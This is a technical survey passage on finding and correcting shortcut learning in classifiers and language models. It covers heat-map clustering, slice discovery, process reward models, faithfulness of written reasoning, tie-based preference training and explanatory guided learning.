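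The rule has two practical limits. First, it requires explaining every instance before choosing any. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, an image network, so explaining 10,000 pictures would take about 69 days. Second, it requires features that mean the same thing in every instance. Words meet this requirement because "rate" is the same feature in any document, but image patches don't, because the seventh patch of one picture is unrelated to the seventh patch of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing patches by properties such as colour and left the problem to later work.

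### Clustering the heat maps

Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, compares whole heat maps, so it doesn't need shared features. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to find the source tag on the horse photographs. They computed the heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the classifier's output backwards through the layers. Each unit receives a share in proportion to its contribution, until every pixel has a score and the scores add up to the output. They then shrank the heat maps to the same small size and clustered them.

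Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain the clustering in detail. One common measure of the similarity between heat maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical heat maps and approaches 0 as they become more different. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. The similarities form a matrix $S$, and the method computes the eigenvalues of $I - D^{-1}S$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the row sums of $S$. If the heat maps fall into $k$ groups with no similarity between them, exactly $k$ eigenvalues are 0. Real groups overlap, so the researcher looks for a large jump between one eigenvalue and the next, which suggests how many groups there are. A person then looks at examples from each group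 and decides whether the reason is sound.

The horse pictures fell into four groups: one for the horse and rider, one for hurdles and other surroundings, one for the source tag in upright pictures, and one for the source tag in wide pictures. The tag probably formed two groups because resizing the heat maps moved it to different places. A person who examined a few pictures from each group would have seen the tag in two of the groups, but this is still far less work than going through every horse picture.

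SpRAy also exposed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected heat maps by hand for all 20 classes in PASCAL VOC. Their neural network had seemed to have better reasons than the classifier that relied on the tag. But its heat maps for aeroplanes fell into clearly separate groups, and in one of them the network relied on the edges of the picture. The researchers had padded the pictures at the borders because the network accepted only square inputs, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the shortcut independently of the heat maps.

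These examples show that clustering can find shortcuts, but not how many it misses. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that SpRAy provides no statistical test of whether a pattern holds across a dataset. The paper proposes dividing images into blocks, ranking the blocks by their importance to each model, and testing whether the rankings differ between models.

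Comparing heat maps pixel by pixel works best for shortcuts that stay in the same place. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) examined a network that recognised melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Clustering the heat maps revealed the kind of black circle a microscope leaves around an image, but not the rulers that doctors had laid beside some moles, because pictures with rulers were scattered across all the groups. The researchers then clustered relevance scores from a layer inside the network, keeping only the highest score for each pattern the layer detects and discarding its position. The pictures with rulers now formed a group.

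### Grouping errors instead of explanations

Slice discovery also produces groups for a person to inspect, but it looks for groups on which the model makes many errors. A slice is a set of instances that share an attribute, such as X-rays of patients with a chest drain. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, count a slice $S$ as a problem if

$$\text{accuracy on } S \;<\; \text{accuracy on all other instances} - \epsilon,$$

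and in experiments with trained models they set $\epsilon$ to 10 percentage points.

The Domino method has three steps. It first converts each instance into a list of numbers with a network that places pictures and phrases in the same space, so that a picture lies close to phrases that describe it. It then fits a mixture model, which assumes that every instance belongs to a hidden group with a typical position in this space, a typical true label and a typical predicted label. This tends to group similar instances that the classifier gets wrong in the same way. Finally, it describes each group with the phrase that best matches the group's average position, after subtracting the average position of the group's most common class.

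Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases in which they knew the slice a method should find. Domino identified it in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Some of the slices came from a correlation between the label and another attribute, as shortcuts do. On slices of this kind in ordinary photographs, the mixture model did worse than a simple method that sorted instances by true and predicted label.

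The definition of a problem slice excludes instances that the model gets right for the wrong reasons. Eyuboglu and colleagues give the example of models that detect collapsed lungs by looking for a chest drain, which doctors insert as treatment. Such a model often misses collapsed lungs without a drain, and slice discovery can find those errors. Its correct predictions for patients with a drain rest on the same shortcut, but accuracy on that slice is high, so the inequality does not hold. Similarly, the mixture model might well put the tagged horses in one group, but nobody would inspect that group for errors. SpRAy can separate them from the other horses because it compares explanations, regardless of whether the predictions are correct.

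Slice discovery can still lead a person to the shortcut indirectly if the data include cases where the shortcut fails. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses the model's errors in such cases. It breaks down the activity inside a network into concepts and calculates how each concept would have to change to improve a wrong prediction. The calculated change might be to add the tag for a horse that the model missed, and to remove the tag for a tagged Ferrari that the model called a horse. A concept that follows this pattern across many errors is probably a shortcut. But if the data contain no tagged cars and the model recognises untagged horses well enough, the method has few errors to use.

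### Common and rare shortcuts

Almost any method of choosing instances will quickly turn up a common shortcut. In the newsgroup data, the word "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belong to the atheism class. Ten random posts would include at least one with this word about 92% of the time. This may be why 75% of people chose the better classifier even when they saw random posts.

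A shortcut found in one instance out of a thousand would appear in only about 1% of random sets of ten. Choosing instances for coverage improves on this only if the budget is large enough. Suppose LIME gives two words a weight of 0.3 wherever they appear, and one appears in a single explanation while the other appears in 100. Their importances are 0.55 and 5.5, so SP-LIME will usually cover many common words before the rare one. Clustering has a similar problem, because a handful of heat maps may end up in a larger group instead of forming their own.

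Delzer and Bender encountered this problem when they tested SpRAy on small datasets where very few images went against the shortcut. SpRAy worked well on an easy example, in which half of the handwritten zeros were red and all other digits were white. It cleanly separated the zeros that the network recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape. But Delzer and Bender conclude that SpRAy struggles when the features are complex or the groups are very unequal in size.

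A very common shortcut can also escape notice if the annotator inspects only unusual groups. Pahde and colleagues looked for concepts that the network used differently from the rest, and found that dominant shortcuts, such as a timestamp they had added to images of the digestive tract, did not always stand out. An unusual group may also reflect sound medical reasoning that the network seldom uses. The annotator therefore has to inspect the large groups as well as the unusual ones, and know the subject.

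### Correcting a whole group at once

An annotator who decides that the model relies on the source tag in a cluster of pictures has judged every picture in that cluster. In 2021, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggested that explanations for groups of predictions could help people debug text classifiers, but they knew of no study that had tried this. Work on images has since developed the idea. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) uses either SpRAy clusters or pictures that strongly show a suspicious concept to label the affected images before correcting the model.

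Pahde and colleagues extended this method so that a few marked images are enough to start with. They train a simple linear classifier to separate the network's internal activity on the marked images from its activity on clean ones. This gives a direction $v$ that represents the shortcut. Every other image $x$, with internal activity $a(x)$, then gets a score:

$$s(x) = v^\top a(x)$$

The annotator checks the highest-scoring images and corrects their marks, and the program recalculates the direction. In tests on several shortcuts, directions generally ranked the affected images better than the best single unit in the network. They also helped find images with rulers that the existing labels had missed. So even if a rare shortcut doesn't form a cluster, an annotator who happens to find a few examples can use them to look for the rest.

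The same direction can correct the model without any retraining. With $v$ scaled to length 1 and $z$ as the average activity on clean images, a method called P-ClArC replaces the activity $a$ on every image with

$$a' = a - v\,v^\top(a - z).$$

After this change, all images have the same value along $v$, so the later layers can no longer use that direction to tell whether a picture contains a ruler. But the correction also affects clean images, so if the direction for rulers overlaps with a real sign of melanoma, the network loses part of that sign too. *ESCAPE* (2023), an interactive tool for finding a model's blind spots, removes a concept only from the instances strongly associated with it.

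P-ClArC and similar methods need labels that show which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender note that researchers usually assume these labels are known in advance. They therefore tested such methods twice, once with correct labels and once with labels from SpRAy, and report that the need for labels limits many methods in practice. The most consistent method in their study was training on generated counterexamples, which doesn't need these labels. Bender had helped develop that method. When Bender and colleagues used a human teacher, the teacher accepted or discarded the generated images one at a time, so this approach doesn't save effort the way group corrections do.

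People can also correct the concepts directly. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes a system by Bontempelli and others for networks that compare parts of a picture with learned typical parts. The user states which learned parts the network may use, and each decision applies wherever that part occurs.

*Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment* (Chai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) turned corrections to concepts into new training pictures. The classifier had to recognise 12 kinds of indoor scene. Online workers looked at heat maps for 240 randomly chosen pictures and named the object that had misled the model and the object it should have used. For each kind of scene, the researchers kept the ten most frequent answers of each type. An image generator then produced pictures of each scene with the recommended objects, and the researchers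 selected those that the model was uncertain about and that least resembled the misleading objects.

| Pictures added to the training data | Accuracy with 1,500 added pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 86.75% |
| Existing pictures, chosen by active learning | 88.08% |
| Generated from concepts listed by GPT-4 | 87.42% |
| Generated from workers' concepts, then selected | 89.92% |

With two other image generators, the selected pictures raised accuracy to 88.52% and 89.08%. Without the selection step, accuracy ranged from 85.25% to 87.57%, depending on the number of pictures, so the gain did not come from the workers' concepts alone. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its result is weak evidence of how well current models could replace the workers.

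The test also doesn't show that the classifier relied less on shortcuts, because the researchers measured accuracy on pictures from the same collection. In their main example, the model mistook an art studio for a museum because of a leather bag, and the recommended object was a camera. A camera doesn't make a room an art studio either, so generating many pictures of studios with cameras could teach the model a new shortcut. Such a mistaken correction would affect the whole class instead of a single picture.

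## Asking for written reasons and checking reasoning steps in language models

The workers who blamed a leather bag for a wrong prediction gave their correction by naming an object. A full sentence can express reasons that annotators can't give by highlighting words or naming an object. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) gives the example of a question about a basketball that has a hole in it but keeps its shape. The question asks what would not be true of the ball, and the correct answer is "full of air". The annotator's reason is that air cannot stay in an object with a hole in it. An annotator couldn't highlight this reason because it isn't in the question.

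A sentence is also harder to train on. A penalty or a counterexample must target a specific part of the input, and a sentence may not refer to any part. Hartmann and Sonntag describe several solutions. A parser can turn the sentence into a rule, the model can learn to write such sentences along with its labels, or it can write a sentence first and predict the label from that sentence alone. They found almost no studies comparing these methods.

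### Asking an expert how two classes differ

Liang, Zou and Yu (*ALICE*, 2020) asked an expert about pairs of classes instead of single instances. The expert answered in words, although the system classified images. In the main experiment, it had to recognise 25 species of North American bird from 15 training pictures of each.

The network converts each picture into a list of numbers, called features. For each species $j$, the method fits a bell-shaped distribution $N_j$ to the features of that species' pictures. It then computes how far apart two species are:

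$$D(j,k) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(N_j \,\|\, N_{jk}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(N_k \,\|\, N_{jk}), \qquad N_{jk} = \tfrac{1}{2}(N_j + N_k)$$

KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. $D$ is close to 0 when the network barely distinguishes two species. Each round, the learner queries the three pairs with the smallest $D$.

The expert was an amateur bird watcher, who saw only the names of the two species and checked a field guide before answering. For ring-billed and California gulls, the expert answered that ring-billed gulls have a black ring near the tip of the bill and California gulls have a red spot on its lower half. A simple parser kept only the word "bill". The program then cropped the bill from every training picture of the two gulls, enlarged the crops and used them as extra training data for a small classifier that only separated these two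 species. The main classifier treated the two gulls as one class, and the small one told them apart.

The parser therefore discarded the ring and the spot, so the network had to learn them from the cuttings. In effect, the sentence became a highlight that applied to two whole classes at once.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 375 pictures | 59.5% |
| 625 pictures, with the extra ones chosen by ordinary active learning | 70.4% to 73.1% |
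| 750 pictures, with the extra ones chosen at random | 75.9% |
| 375 pictures and 12 explanations | 76.1% |
| The same, but with cuttings of random body parts | 64.4% |
| The same, but with random pairs of species | 42.7% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that one explanation was worth about 30 labelled pictures. This overstates the explanations' value, because the image crops relied on body-part positions that people had already marked in every picture. Using random pairs gave worse results than using no explanations, probably because grouping unrelated species damaged the classifier. The result for random pairs therefore doesn't show how much well-chosen questions improved the use of the expert's time.

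In a smaller test, the system classified the relationship between two people in a photograph, such as teammates or colleagues. The researchers took explanations from a database of objects that tend to appear with each relationship, rather than asking people to write them. Eight of these explanations raised accuracy from 33.7% to 36.4%.

The expert never sees a prediction or the model's reason for it, so the method can supply correct reasons but cannot expose the model's wrong ones. A shortcut can also prevent a query. If every horse picture had the source tag and no dog picture did, the tag would separate the two classes in the network's features, and the learner would not query the expert about how horses differ from dogs.

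### Using earlier explanations to choose the next query

In *Beyond Labels*, Yao, Jindal and colleagues (2023) used people's earlier reasons to select individual examples for annotation. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, if one sentence describes a child as blond and the other describes the same child as brown-haired, the label is "contradiction", and the annotator might explain that a blond child would not have brown hair.

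The learner scores each unlabelled text $x_i$ by its average similarity in meaning to the explanations $e_p$ collected so far:

$$\text{score}(x_i) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \mathrm{sim}(x_i, e_p)$$

$P$ is the set of instances that already have an explanation. The learner sorts the pool by this score and picks instances at equal intervals down the list, so each batch ranges from texts that closely resemble earlier explanations to texts that hardly do. In the first round, when there are no explanations yet, it compares the texts with one another.

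The annotator gives a label and a written explanation for each queried text. One language model learns to write similar explanations, and a second learns to predict the label from the text and a generated explanation. The second model trains on generated explanations because new texts will not come with human ones.

Yao and colleagues simulated the annotator by looking up labels and explanations that people had already written for e-SNLI, a public dataset. The system's average accuracy was 55% after 180 queries and 72% after 450, compared with 87% when it was trained on all 549,367 examples. Over 80 trials, the selection rule did better than random selection, selection of the least confident predictions, and a version that compared texts only with earlier texts.

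This is evidence that explanations help a learner choose a representative sample. But the rule doesn't use the current model's predictions or its reasons for them, so a text that the model gets right for the wrong reasons is no more likely to be selected than any other.

Yao and colleagues also tried replacing the model that wrote explanations with FLAN-T5-XL, a larger language model that was not trained on the annotators' explanations during the experiment. The system was more accurate with FLAN-T5-XL than with the original model, which was trained on human explanations. However, FLAN-T5-XL's training data already included both test datasets, and the researchers expect people to remain necessary for specialised tasks.

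### Ranking texts by the model's own explanation

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *XAL*, select texts partly by how little probability the model gives to the explanation it has written. Their model has an encoder, which reads the text and predicts a label, and a decoder, which writes an explanation. People supply the labels and ChatGPT supplies the explanations used in training. For each labelled text, ChatGPT explains the correct label and also argues for the wrong ones. The decoder then learns to write the explanation of the correct label and to score it above the others. The score of an explanation $e$ is the average log probability of its words or parts of words:

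$$p(e) = \frac{1}{|e|}\sum_t \log P(e_t \mid x, e_{<t})$$

To choose queries, the model writes an explanation for every text in the pool. The learner combines its score $p_i$ with the label entropy $c_i$:

$$s_i = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\cdot\frac{e^{-p_i}}{\sum_k e^{-p_k}} + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\cdot\frac{e^{c_i}}{\sum_k e^{c_k}}$$

Luo and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.5$, which gives the explanation a third of the weight and the label entropy two thirds.

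Suppose the pool contains two texts. The model gives its label for text A a probability of 98%, but the words of its explanation have a typical probability of only 14% ($p = -2$). For text B, the label has a probability of 60% and the words of the explanation have a typical probability of 61% ($p = -0.5$). Uncertainty sampling would query B. The combined score is 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B, so querying by combined score selects A. A text with a confident label can therefore reach the annotator if the model gives the words of its explanation a low probability.

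However, the score measures only the probability the model assigns to an explanation, and a wrong explanation can have a high probability. If the model has learned to justify a label with a stock phrase unrelated to the text, the phrase scores well and the text stays in the pool. Training on good and bad explanations is meant to prevent this, but it only partly worked. On two of the tasks, the trained model scored the explanation of the correct label higher in 74% and 79% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

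Luo and colleagues tested the method on six tasks. The table gives F1 scores with 500 labelled texts, averaged over nine runs.

| Task | Entropy, no explanations | Entropy, with explanations in training | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one text follows from another | 77.7 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Whether two texts mean the same | 80.9 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| Sentiment about part of a restaurant visit | 71.2 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
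| Stance on Covid-19 measures | 64.3 | 63.9 | 67.2 |
| Agreement between a comment and a reply | 57.3 | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| Relevance of a scientific paper | 62.6 | 66.2 | 66.9 |

Selecting texts by the combined score gave the best results on every task, on average 1.9 points above selecting by entropy with explanations in training. Luo and colleagues attribute this difference to the selection rule. But the model used with the combined score was already 1.6 points ahead on average with the first 100 texts, before either rule had selected anything. Most of the final lead may therefore come from differences in training or from chance.

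The source of the explanations also affected the results. On the restaurant reviews, explanations from GPT-4 gave a slightly higher score than those from ChatGPT. When three doctoral students wrote the explanations and labels instead, the scores were lower than with ChatGPT, perhaps because the students wrote in different styles. So in the main experiments, people only labelled the texts for which the model's explanations looked weak, and never corrected its reasons.

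### Marking the steps of a solution

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its steps before the answer, so an annotator can mark each step right or wrong. A separate model, called a process reward model, learns from these marks to estimate the probability that a step is correct. Developers can use it to pick the best of many solutions, or to reward good steps when they train the language model.

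Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 such marks on 75,000 solutions, written by a model based on GPT-4. For most of the data, labellers stopped at the first wrong step. The researchers didn't want to spend the labellers' time on obvious mistakes, so they selected "convincing wrong-answer solutions" in four steps:

1. Generate many solutions to each problem.
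2. Check the final answers automatically and keep the solutions whose answer is wrong.
3. Score these with the current reward model, by multiplying the probabilities it gives to the individual steps.
4. Show the labellers the solutions with the highest scores.

If a reward model gives each step of a four-step solution a probability of 0.95, the solution scores 0.81. If one step has a probability of 0.3 instead, the score drops to 0.26. This moves the solution down the list, since the reward model has probably already detected the error. When a solution scores 0.81 but its answer is wrong, the reward model must have overrated at least one step. Checking solutions against the answer key therefore finds confident mistakes, which uncertainty sampling skips.

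Lightman and colleagues estimate that this kind of selection needs 2.6 times less data than random selection. They simulated the comparison because running it with people would have cost too much. A large reward model replaced the labellers, and smaller models learned from its marks. The selection also differed slightly from the one used with people. Only 80% of the chosen solutions had to have a wrong answer, and the model that ranked them stayed the same throughout. When the researchers retrained that model between rounds, as they had when collecting the human marks, training became unstable and the results did not improve.

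The rule leaves out most solutions that reach the right answer through a bad step, the mathematical counterpart of the watermarked horse. In the main phase of data collection, only 13.2% of the solutions shown to labellers ended in a correct answer, and some of those were included because the researchers added them by hand or the automatic check made a mistake.

In another simulation, Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on a single verdict for each whole solution. The models did noticeably better when the verdict came from the large reward model than when it came from checking the final answer. The researchers think this is because the large reward model could reject solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

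### Selecting doubtful steps whatever the answer

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, select solutions without looking at the final answer. Their reward model, ActPRM, has many output layers, called heads, that share one language model but start from different random values. Each head estimates the probability that a step is correct. For step $i$, let $\mu_i$ be the average of these estimates and $\sigma_i$ their standard deviation. The learner queries a solution if any step up to and including the first predicted error satisfies

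$$\max(\mu_i,\, 1-\mu_i) < 0.95 \quad \text{or} \quad \sigma_i > 0.005.$$

A step with an average of 0.80 triggers a query because the prediction is uncertain, while a step with an average of 0.97 triggers one only if the heads disagree enough. Steps after the first predicted error don't count, since it is hard to say what would make them correct.

The marks came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, so ActPRM saves computation rather than people's time. It labelled half of a pool of 100,000 solutions and matched the result of labelling them all, with an F1 score of 67.3% on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. Duan and colleagues then applied the rule to about 1.06 million solutions and labelled the 563,030 it selected. The F1 score rose to 75.0%, compared with 74.3% for the best earlier model of that size, which they estimate had needed about five times the labelling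 effort. QwQ-32B scored 81.6% on the same test, so some of its marks were presumably wrong.

ActPRM can query solutions with a correct answer and a doubtful step, which Lightman and colleagues' rule mostly excludes. But like other forms of uncertainty sampling, it tends to overlook a solution when all the heads confidently approve a bad step. If that solution also has a correct answer, both rules are likely to miss it.

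Work from 2026 has mostly tried to make better use of machine-made marks. A common way to make them is to have a language model continue a solution from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the correct answer. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied 565,096 solutions to problems with images, in which a step counts as right if at least one of 16 continuations succeeds. They selected solutions that contain both right and wrong steps and whose right steps reliably lead to the correct answer. Training on the best 10% by this measure matched training on all of them. All the marks existed beforehand, so the method reduces the amount of training but not the amount of labelling.

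Other methods direct the checking effort differently. *SAPO* (2026) has a reward model locate the first likely error, then checks that point again with new continuations. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) selects whole problems for annotation by how uncertain the model's reasoning is over eight attempts. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a symbolic checker to produce faulty solutions whose first error is known.

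Human marks are still useful. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision* describes them as reliable but expensive, and notes that finding the first error is still difficult for reward models. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatically generated step labels can still be worse than human annotations or language models' judgements, although keeping only the labels that different methods agree on improves reliability.

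### Whether written reasoning shows what the model relied on

A written reason can be unfaithful, just as a heat map can, and its fluency may make this harder to notice. Luo and colleagues tested their model's explanations by asking people to guess the predicted label from the explanation alone. The guesses matched the prediction in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. This agreement doesn't show that the label depended on the explanation, and in their model it couldn't have, because the encoder predicts the label whether or not the decoder generates an explanation. The encoder could rely on a shortcut while the decoder gives a sensible reason for the same label.

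The system of Yao and colleagues passes the explanation to the model that predicts the label, so the explanation can influence the prediction. But that model also receives the original text and could predict the label from the text alone. Giving the model only the explanation would prevent this, although a shortcut could still determine which explanation the system writes.

Reasoning steps are more likely to be the real reasons, because the model writes them before the answer and can use them to reach it. But recent work on step marks shows that a correct answer doesn't always follow from the steps before it. Duan and colleagues (2025) note that language models make mistakes in their reasoning even when the final answer is correct. Li and colleagues (2026) found that many steps counted as right had led to the correct answer in only a few of the 16 continuations, sometimes because the model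 corrected itself later.

A mark records whether a step is correct, not whether the model used it. Every step in a solution could be correct even if the model had recognised the answer from a similar problem, and an annotator who checked the steps would find nothing to correct. Rewarding steps that annotators approve of might improve the text more than the reasoning behind it, as happens when a penalty improves a heat map but leaves the shortcut in the model. Lightman and colleagues expect step marks to encourage reasoning that people can follow and endorse, but their experiments don't test this because they trained only reward models on the marks, not the model that wrote the solutions.

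As with heat maps, a more direct test is to change the suspected shortcut and see whether the output changes.

### Choosing pairs without collecting reasons

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) builds this test into the choice of data for preference training, in which a language model learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. If the preferred answers also tend to be longer or more flattering, the model can learn to favour length or flattery. Adding more comparisons of the same kind doesn't remove this shortcut.

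Their remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ in an irrelevant attribute. In one experiment, the model had to recommend hotels. A hotel's quality depended mainly on its price, distance and star rating, while seven other details, such as the building's age, were only correlated with quality in the training data. To make a tie, the researchers copied the preferred hotel's profile and replaced those seven details. The copy resembles a counterexample, except that the model learns to treat the two profiles as equally good.

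For each tie, the learner computes the margin $m$, the difference between the rewards that the trained model implicitly gives to the two answers. The margin should be 0. Under simplifying assumptions, including a model that is linear in its features, Moya and colleagues show that the expected reduction in reliance on irrelevant attributes is proportional to

$$m \tanh(m/2).$$

A tie with a margin of 2 should therefore help about 76 times as much as one with a margin of 0.2, and a tie with no margin should not help at all. The simplest rule is to pick the ties with the largest absolute margins, whereas uncertainty sampling would pick those with the smallest.

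Another rule uses more computation to estimate each tie's influence directly and account for how the rest of the model would adjust, since training on some ties can increase the reliance. The rule that uses less computation did about as well in most tests and better in one.

The researchers tested both rules on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, using test data in which the irrelevant attributes pointed to the worse answer. With 500 ties, accuracy on the hotel task was 92.1% with the large-margin rule and 74.6% with random ties. In another task, where the safer of two answers usually contained more emojis, the accuracies were 68.4% with the large-margin rule and 59.3% with random ties. On the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones.

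This method uses no explanations or corrections, so it avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations. However, someone must know which attributes are irrelevant and be able to change them without changing the answer's quality. That is easy with emojis and hotel details that the researchers added themselves, but in ordinary preference data, someone would first have to discover the shortcut.

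## Confident mistakes the learner cannot find, and letting people choose

Most of the query rules above score an instance using the model's own probabilities or explanations, so they can miss unknown unknowns, the regions where the model is confident and wrong. In *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) argue that missing these regions slows learning and also misleads the annotator. An annotator who judges the model by its queries never sees its most confident mistakes and may trust it too much. They propose letting the annotator choose the instances, guided by a short summary of the whole model.

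### Twenty-five red clusters

The researchers demonstrate the problem on artificial data, a square containing 941 blue points and 100 red ones. The red points form 25 small clusters in a grid of five by five, and the blue points fill the space between them. The classifier is a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which measures how close a new point $x$ is to a training example $x'$:

$$k(x, x') = \exp(-\gamma\,\|x - x'\|^2), \qquad \gamma = 100$$

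With such a large $\gamma$, a training example affects only the predictions for points close to it. The coordinates run from 0 to 1, so neighbouring clusters are roughly 0.2 apart. At that distance the kernel is $e^{-4}$, or about 0.02, compared with 1 at the training example. Learning about one red cluster therefore has almost no effect on predictions in the next one.

Training starts with five labelled points, including two or three red ones, which come from at most three of the 25 clusters. Uncertainty sampling then queries points around the edges of those clusters, where the classifier is uncertain. The classifier labels the other clusters blue, and uncertainty sampling ignores them. After 140 queries, uncertainty sampling has found only a few of the clusters.

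Meanwhile the classifier improves around the clusters it has found. The annotator sees more and more correct predictions, and the local explanations of those predictions may be correct too, but neither reveals the clusters the classifier has missed.

Other selection rules also do poorly on these data. A rule that favours points typical of the pool doesn't help, because the red clusters are no denser than their surroundings. A random sample of 100 points would contain about ten red ones, from about eight clusters on average.

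The missing clusters are unknown unknowns, like the tagged Ferrari, but they arise because the classifier has no examples from those clusters, not because it learned a shortcut. A label from each cluster would begin to fix the problem. Popordanoska and colleagues write that unknown unknowns are common when one class is rare or when the data change over time, and that they matter most when a wrong label has serious consequences.

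### Measuring how much the queries flatter the model

To measure narrative bias, the researchers compare the model's performance on its queries with its performance on new data. Let $L_t(x_t)$ be the loss of the classifier in round $t$ on that round's query, and let $R_T$ be the expected loss of the final classifier on new data. Then

$$\mathrm{NB} = R_T - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(x_t).$$

A positive value means that the queries make the model look better than it is. The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would make the value negative in that case. But its experiments use the F1 score on the queries minus the F1 score on the test set, which gives the same sign as the version above.

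For example, if a model gets 10 of its 100 queries wrong but has an error rate of 40% on new data, its narrative bias is $0.40 - 0.10 = 0.30$.

The formula gives old and recent queries equal weight. Suppose a model got half of its first 50 queries wrong and all of the next 50 right, and its error rate on new data is 25%. The formula gives a bias of 0, although an annotator who mainly remembers the recent queries would think the model was nearly perfect. Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is partly subjective and that others are possible. The definition also covers only labels. They could define a similar bias for explanations, but measuring it requires known correct explanations, which few datasets have.

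A developer could avoid overselling a model by testing it on a random labelled sample. Estimating accuracy to within ten percentage points takes about 100 labels, as many as the whole budget in the researchers' main experiments. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020), an earlier version of the work, adds that a validation set wouldn't give the annotator the same information as a summary of the model. A single score, for instance, doesn't show where the errors are.

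### Looking for a rule that is wrong

The researchers call their method explanatory guided learning. Each round has five steps:

1. Train the classifier $h$ on the labelled set.
2. Summarize $h$ as a short list of rules, $g$.
3. Show the person each rule with the instances it covers, labelled as the rule would label them.
4. Ask the person for an instance that a rule labels wrongly, along with its correct label.
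5. Add this instance to the labelled set.

The second step is known as distillation. It looks for the rules that minimise

$$M(h, g) + \lambda\,\Omega(g),$$

where $M$ measures how much the rules differ from the classifier, $\Omega$ measures how complicated they are, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Distillation can use unlabelled instances, because it compares the rules with the classifier's predictions and not with the truth.

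One rule in the paper, from a dataset of hepatitis patients, predicts death for a patient between 38.5 and 48.5 years old whose alkaline phosphatase, a liver enzyme, is above 73. A doctor could judge this rule without looking at any patient's record, and then search for a patient who fits it and survived. A person can also skip the rules and scan the labelled instances for mistakes. Starting with the rules can be quicker, since there were usually 5 to 30 rules but hundreds or thousands of instances.

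The researchers stress that showing the rules but letting the learner pick the queries would not be enough, because unknown unknowns would still affect which queries it picks.

But a rule can also hide a small group of mistakes. For example, a rule that predicts blue across a fifth of the square, where the classifier has found no red clusters, would cover about 188 blue points and 20 red ones and be right 90% of the time. A person who doesn't already know about the red clusters there has little reason to reject it. A rule can also be wrong about an instance that the classifier gets right, and then the classifier learns very little from the new example.

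The method is less suited to a model that is right for the wrong reasons. Suppose one rule is that a picture with the source tag shows a horse. The annotator may see that this is a bad reason but can respond only with an instance that breaks the rule, and the pool has none if every tagged picture in it shows a horse. The same happens in the colors problem, where every image satisfies both rules or neither. The researchers mention that experts could create such an instance, for example by pasting the tag onto a picture of a car, but their experiments use only instances from the pool. The rules also need to use features that people can understand, such as age or the presence of a tag, rather than individual pixels.

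Other systems let the person correct the rule itself. Teso and colleagues describe two. One, by Daly and others (2021), leaves the model unchanged and applies the person's edits to its predictions. This works less well when the edits differ greatly from what the model has learned. The other, FROTE (2022), generates training instances that follow the edited rules and retrains the model on them. Changing one condition in a rule can affect many instances, but different people's edits may conflict.

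### A bound on the error

Popordanoska and colleagues argue that the rules can help a person choose good examples, and they support this with a result on teaching. In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) studied a teacher who knows the correct label of every instance and tries to teach the learner all of them with few examples. If the teacher doesn't know what kinds of classifier the learner can produce and never looks at its predictions, choosing examples at random works as well as any other method. A teacher who can check the predictions does much better.

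The procedure gives each instance in the set $X$ a weight of $1/|X|$ and a random threshold. In each round, the teacher finds all the instances that the current classifier gets wrong, and doubles their weights until the weights add up to at least 1. When an instance's weight passes its threshold, the teacher gives that instance to the learner as an example. Instances that the learner repeatedly gets wrong are therefore the most likely to become examples. Let $t$ be the size of the smallest set of examples that would be enough, and $|H|$ the number of classifiers the learner can produce. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the procedure finishes within $t \log_2(2|X|)$ rounds, and the expected number of examples is at most

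$$\big(1 + t \log_2(2|X|)\big)\big(\ln |H| + \ln \tfrac{1}{\delta}\big).$$

In one of their tests, a classifier trained on 19 examples came within one percentage point of its accuracy when trained on all 4,000.

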